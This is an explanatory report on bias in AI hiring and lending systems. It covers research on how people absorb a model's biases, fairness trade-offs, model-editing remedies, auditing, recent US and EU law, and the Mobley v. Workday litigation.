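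The models were tested on old applications, so nobody knows how most of the applicants they chose would have done in an interview. Li and colleagues estimated this from similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimate would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that weren't in the data. Li and colleagues could check for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, so there was little sign that recruiters had spotted anything the data missed. A more basic limitation is that hiring reflects the company's own judgment, which may be biased, and few of the records included later job performance.

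Li and colleagues found no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months, so the results also don't show that exploration corrected a mistaken belief. The period may have been too short, and the models could learn only from people the company had actually interviewed. The researchers then simulated a steady improvement in Black applicants until the company would have hired all of them. The exploring model detected the improvement much sooner than the standard one. When the researchers instead made minority applicants weaker, the exploring model chose far fewer of them, so exploration doesn't guarantee any group a share of the interviews.

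There is some evidence from real employers that hiring people from unfamiliar groups can have lasting effects. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Conrad Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action led to persistent gains in minority representation. The gains are consistent with employers learning from the people they hired, but the policy could also have changed how they recruited.

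### When low expectations come true

In the 45% example, the lender is wrong about group B. But a low expectation can also become accurate if people stop preparing for jobs or loans they don't expect to get. Arrow made this point about investment in skills. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed it into a model in which two equally able groups can end up with different levels of skill because employers expect different things of them.

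In a simple version, a job is worth 100 to a worker, and the cost of training for it is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the group. The employer can't see who has trained, but it has a test that 90% of trained people and 30% of untrained people pass. It hires only people who are more likely than not to be trained.

If the employer expects 60% of the group to be trained, anyone who passes has an 82% chance of being trained, so it hires everyone who passes. Training then raises a person's chance of the job by 60 points, which is worth 60. Everyone whose training costs less than 60 gets trained, and the employer's expectation turns out to be right. But if the employer expects only 10% to be trained, someone who passes has a 25% chance of being trained, so it hires nobody. Training is then worthless, so nobody trains, and the low expectation is confirmed too.

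Accepting 5% at random doesn't solve this problem. The employer would find that its random hires are untrained, as it expected, and people would still have no reason to train because their chance of being hired would be 5% either way. The employer would have to promise to hire those who pass the test and keep that promise long enough for people to respond by training. An employer also can't try out people who have stopped applying.

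Coate and Loury's theoretical argument proves that expectations can sustain a gap between equally able groups, but not that they explain the gap at any particular bank or employer.

### People who adopt a model's bias

Employers often rely on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes. In one survey, 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Human review helps only if the reviewers don't simply go along with the model.

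In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 online participants, who made 1,526 usable decisions. Each decision involved five male candidates: two white men and two from one other racial group, all about equally qualified, and a fifth who was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who left out the unqualified man had to favour one of the two groups. The researchers invented the AI recommendations and controlled how biased they were. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

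| Recommendations shown | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Probability that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

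Severe bias towards white candidates raised the probability by 41 percentage points compared with no recommendations, and severe bias the other way lowered it by 40. Participants resisted slightly when the bias was severe, but they followed moderate bias almost exactly. The recommendations sometimes strongly influenced even participants who rated them as poor.

The design probably made people unusually easy to influence. With four equally good candidates for three places, a recommendation could break the tie, and following it didn't mean hiring a worse person. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. The researchers measured unaided choices only before participants saw any recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone's own views changed. But if an employer retrains its model on reviewers' choices, even temporary influence can put the software's bias back into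 the data as human judgment.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) looked for lasting influence in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time (d = 0.34, or about a third of a standard deviation). A neural network trained on their answers amplified this tendency, classifying sets as sad 65% of the time.

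Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, giving their own answer each time before seeing the network's. They had answered "sad" 50% of the time before the network was introduced, but their initial answers were "sad" an average of 56% of the time once it was (d = 0.84), and 61% in the last block of trials. A group of 50 who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change (d = 0.10). When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants still became more biased, but less so, which suggests that people gave the answers more weight when they thought an AI had produced them.

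People learned from accurate algorithms too. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by 2 points (d = 0.28). Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32). In follow-ups with 50 people each, longer exposure to a single algorithm had larger effects (d = 0.72 for bias and 0.64 for accuracy).

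The third experiment, with 100 participants, is the closest to hiring. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results were white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the rate went from 28% to 27% (d = 0.46 for the difference between the groups).

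These experiments test how bias passes from people to a model, or from a model to people, but they don't repeat the cycle. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the answers of people who had learned from the first, so their results don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. The results also don't establish how long the effects last.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), which included an experiment with 199 participants, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute found that people who had made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI kept making its errors after its help ended. Their 2026 paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people picked up less of the bias if they were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they were told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who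 received it along with the AI's advice still made more errors than people who had no AI.

### Feedback in systems already in use

Evidence from working systems is less complete. Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions. A possible case in lending involves Earnest, which allegedly built a later model partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Earnest denied the allegation. The published documents don't show whether any disparity grew from one model to the next.

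Gaps can also shrink while a system is in use, as the gender gap in shortlisting did at Barcelona's employment agency. But researchers can't attribute a change over several years to feedback alone, because the applicants and the economy change too. They would need to know which decisions were used to train each new version of the model, and how people would have fared if the model hadn't screened them. A lender can collect evidence about how unscreened applicants fare by accepting a small random share of applicants.

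## What reduces the discrimination, and what does the law allow?

A lender that accepts some applicants at random can learn how well they repay, but it still has to decide which differences between groups to correct. Reducing one difference can increase another, and in the United States the most direct way to correct a miscalibrated lending model is illegal.

### Why one fix can't meet every aim

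In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that explains much of the conflict. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whom its model flags as likely to default. Precision is the share of flagged people who would in fact default. The miss rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the model fails to flag. The false-positive rate is the share of people who would repay but whom the model flags anyway. If p is the group's base rate of default, then

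false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here is what that means for two groups of 1,000 applicants, when 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Flagged, and would default | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 67 | 133 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
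| Miss rate | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 8% | 22% |

The model's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it catches the same share of defaulters in each. But among people who would repay, those in group B are almost three times as likely to be turned away as those in group A.

The bank could bring group B's false-positive rate down to 8% by flagging fewer Bs. If precision stays at 60%, the model must then miss 81% of the group's defaulters, and the number of Bs who receive loans and default rises from 200 to 325. Alternatively, the bank could find a model with an 8% false-positive rate and a 50% miss rate in both groups. Precision in group B would then be 80%, so a flagged B would be more likely to default than a flagged A. In the table, the bank accepts 83% of group A and 67% of group B, an impact ratio of exactly 0.8, so the model passes the four-fifths rule even though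 its false-positive rates are very unequal.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. It isn't specific to machine learning, since a loan officer with the same precision and miss rates would produce the same false positive rates for the same applicants.

Better information can still reduce errors in both groups. If precision rose to 90% and the miss rate fell to 10% in both groups, the false-positive rates would be 2.5% and 6.7%. The gap between them would shrink from 14 percentage points to about 4, although their ratio would stay the same because it depends only on the base rates. By contrast, moving a threshold mostly trades one error for another, and balancing clusters changes who is grouped with whom without making any prediction more accurate. This analysis assumes the recorded base rates are accurate, which is a mistake if the labels are biased.

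### Giving the model the protected trait

An aware model can correct a blind model's miscalibration by learning a separate adjustment for each group.

Suppose that half the applicants with the same credit file are women, and that 8% of the women and 12% of the men would default. A blind model gives them all a risk of 10%. The lender in the earlier pricing example, which wants to earn 8%, would charge everyone 20% interest. With accurate risks, it would charge the women 17.4% and the men 22.7%. The blind model makes the women pay 2.6 percentage points too much and the men 2.7 points too little.

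The best evidence for calibration is the fintech audit by Coots and colleagues, in which it would have helped women and hurt Black applicants. The same might happen elsewhere, since they cite work in which business credit scores underestimated the risk of late payment for minority-owned firms. Calibration makes prices match risk, so someone mainly concerned that too few Black applicants get loans may not want it.

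Coots and colleagues explain that US lenders also face a legal conflict. Price gaps that don't reflect risk could count as disparate impact, but using race or gender to remove them would be disparate treatment. A lender could instead look for other permitted features that explain the difference, but it may not know what they are or be able to collect them. Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses race or gender only in training, doesn't restore calibration because everyone still gets the same adjustment, averaged across groups.

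### Choosing among equally accurate models

Developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate overall but accept different people. If one of them has a smaller gap between groups, a lender could use it without giving the model anyone's race. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

"Equally accurate" needs care, as these invented results for 100 applicants from each group show. Eighty As and 70 Bs would repay.

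| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As accepted (of whom would repay) | 70 (65) | 68 (63) |
| Bs accepted (of whom would repay) | 40 (36) | 48 (41) |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 142 | 142 |
| Impact ratio | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Profit, at +10 per repaid loan and −60 per default | 470 | 320 |

Both models are right 71% of the time, and Model 2 has a clearly better impact ratio, but it earns the bank a third less. A lender that measured only accuracy would miss the lost profit, because accuracy counts refusing a good borrower and lending to one who defaults as equally bad, while the bank loses far more on the default. If the lender measured only profit, it might reject Model 2, although 150 could be a reasonable price for accepting eight more Bs.

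Chance can also make a model look less discriminatory than it is. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that would each accept 60% of As and 40% of Bs in the long run, and tests each on 400 Bs. If chance affects each model's result independently, the model that accepts the most Bs in its test will accept about 46% of them. Its impact ratio will appear to be 0.77 when it is really 0.67, and the apparent gain will disappear with new applicants. The developer can guard against this by testing the chosen model on people whose data weren't used to choose it.

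Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas address this difficulty in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). They find that formal definitions have fundamental problems when they compare models without such held-out data, and conclude that no purely numerical definition is adequate. Courts would have to ask whether an alternative was reasonable. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how well a company can search for alternatives in advance, though they describe these limits as weak. A lender can't cite them as a reason never to search, because changing a model's technical settings can be enough to alter its fairness result, as Hurlin and colleagues found.

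The law on this kind of search is also unsettled. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. A lender that compares models before using any of them may be in a safer position because it takes nothing away from anyone who has already been approved, but it still uses data on race to choose a model.

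### Editing what a language model represents

An employer that screens résumés with a language model can't retrain it as easily as a bank can refit a credit formula, and written instructions to ignore race often fail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks instead tested changing the numbers that a model computes while it reads an application.

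The method starts with examples that differ in race or sex. The average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two groups gives a direction, v, along which it represents the trait. As the model reads a new application, the software moves its internal state h to a neutral position, m, along that direction:

edited h = h − (h · v − m) × v

Here v has length 1. Suppose the state had only two numbers, (5, 10), with v = (0.6, 0.8) and m = 7. The state's position along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, which is 4 more than m. Subtracting 4 × v gives (2.6, 6.8), whose position along v is 7. The subtraction doesn't change anything the model represents at right angles to v.

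The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates, which had reached 12 percentage points, to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It caused little loss of general ability. The directions came from a simple artificial data set but still worked on realistic hiring prompts.

The employer needs access to the model's internal numbers, so this works for open models but not for those available only through the developer's website or programming interface. Gonen and Goldberg found that neutralizing one gender direction in word embeddings left plenty of information about gender elsewhere, which is another reason for caution. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions, which matter more to an applicant than whether someone could still recover the trait. But they used matched applications, which leave out differences in work history between men and women. If a model rejects everyone with a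 career break, editing its representation of sex won't help the women who took one.

### Why auditors should test each position

Any of these remedies can appear to work on average but fail for a particular job. In the pymetrics data, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule overall, but about a tenth of the positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found that 30.7% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of those positions.

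The researchers recommend that regulators and auditors calculate impact ratios for each position. Single positions have fewer applicants, which makes gaps harder to detect. Suppose a tool recommends half of several thousand white applicants for a job, and 30 Black applicants apply. The difference becomes statistically significant only if the tool recommends fewer than about 32% of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.64. The test would usually miss a true ratio of 0.75. Auditors therefore need to report how large a gap each test could have detected, and they can look for the same pattern across similar positions at one employer.

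For lending, Coots and colleagues suggest that regulators adopt their profit test because it requires only borrowers' demographics and payment records, not the lender's secret score.

### Federal law after the 2025 order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers credit generally, doesn't mention disparate impact by name, so the legal basis for these claims is weaker there.

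In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said its examiners would stop looking for disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to state that the act doesn't recognize disparate-impact claims. A final rule would replace the older position that it does, so a lender should check the current text of Regulation B before relying on that position.

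In employment, the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025, according to an internal memo that the Associated Press obtained. The federal government moved further away from disparate-impact enforcement when the Justice Department issued a 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines and the EEOC proposed to rescind them. Applicants whose complaints the agency closes can still sue, but they have to pay for the lawyers and statisticians and lack the agency's power to demand records.

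The federal changes haven't loosened the ban on disparate treatment, so a US lender still can't use a model that takes protected traits such as race as inputs. They mainly reduce the pressure on companies to look for less discriminatory alternatives.

### State and city rules

States can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did when it settled with Earnest three months after the executive order. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in recruitment, hiring or promotion. Because the ban depends on the effect, a complainant does not have to prove intent. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people when they use AI for these decisions.

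California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and make an employer's efforts to test for bias, or the lack of them, relevant to a discrimination claim. Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026, and bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

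New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex and race, and must publish a summary and notify candidates. The law relies on this disclosure and sets no minimum ratio. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills notes, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits.

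In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement and judged it ineffective. The city's consumer protection department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaint line, and three-quarters of them didn't reach the right place.

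Even with full compliance, audits could miss serious gaps. The city's guidance describes audits that use a vendor's historical data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance doesn't distinguish between pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Companies that use such a system must monitor the results, tell applicants about the system and assign trained staff to oversee it. Lenders must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

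The act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This makes testing easier than it is for a US lender that has to guess race from names and addresses. This permission doesn't by itself allow a lender to charge people different prices by ethnicity or sex, which other EU laws restrict.

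These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with a latest start date of December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems. Companies should check the act's current text before relying on either date. EU discrimination law, including its ban on indirect discrimination, applies in the meantime.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched US case concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and been rejected each time. According to the trade publication HR Dive, he inferred that software had made the decisions because some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night.

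A run of 100 rejections is hard to interpret. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026), or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, only about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. But chances differ greatly between people and jobs, and with so many applicants, long runs of rejection will happen without any discrimination, so the case depends on evidence about groups.

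Workday first argued that it isn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. She distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, which left the claim of disparate impact.

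In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed, for the time being, on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's platform uses pymetrics, with models trained on a company's current employees. Workday said the feature only connects to other companies' products.

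The judge reasoned that the applicants shared one central question, whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on people over 40. She held that they could pursue it together even though their qualifications differed and employers gave the recommendations different weight. The standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and meeting it only means that other applicants receive notice and can join. She did not weigh evidence on whether the tools discriminate. The collective excludes people whom an employer screened using only its own criteria.

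Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that Judge Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* reports that she refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. The question remains open nationally because two federal appeals courts in other regions have sided with employers. Age claims are easier for employers to defend against than race claims, since an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

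On June 22, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss most of a revised complaint. She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, note that under this reasoning Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs. The judge also kept a disability claim, which alleges that the software can screen out people because of medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, similar to the earlier examples of proxies. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

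Workday says the claims are false. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its technology considers only job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But a tool that doesn't use applicants' ages can still favor younger applicants. The plaintiffs can't see Workday's bias-testing data because a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

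The plaintiffs also failed to get the applicant records they would need to audit each position. The court refused to make Workday hand over the records because they belong to its customers, the employers, and sit in accounts that Workday may not freely open. Strydom concludes that an employer that wants to defend its screening will need its own evidence, since it can't count on seeing the vendor's tests.

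In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposed certification on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that nothing shows its AI ever scored most of the people in the collective. The company also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the available data don't include it.

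Workday also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If so, a rejection alone is poor evidence that the AI was responsible. But this can't show whether the tools put older applicants at a disadvantage. Testing that would require comparing selection rates by age, for similar jobs, with the features on and off.

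On March 9, 2027, Judge Lin will hear both motions, which concern whether the applicants can sue as a group. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.
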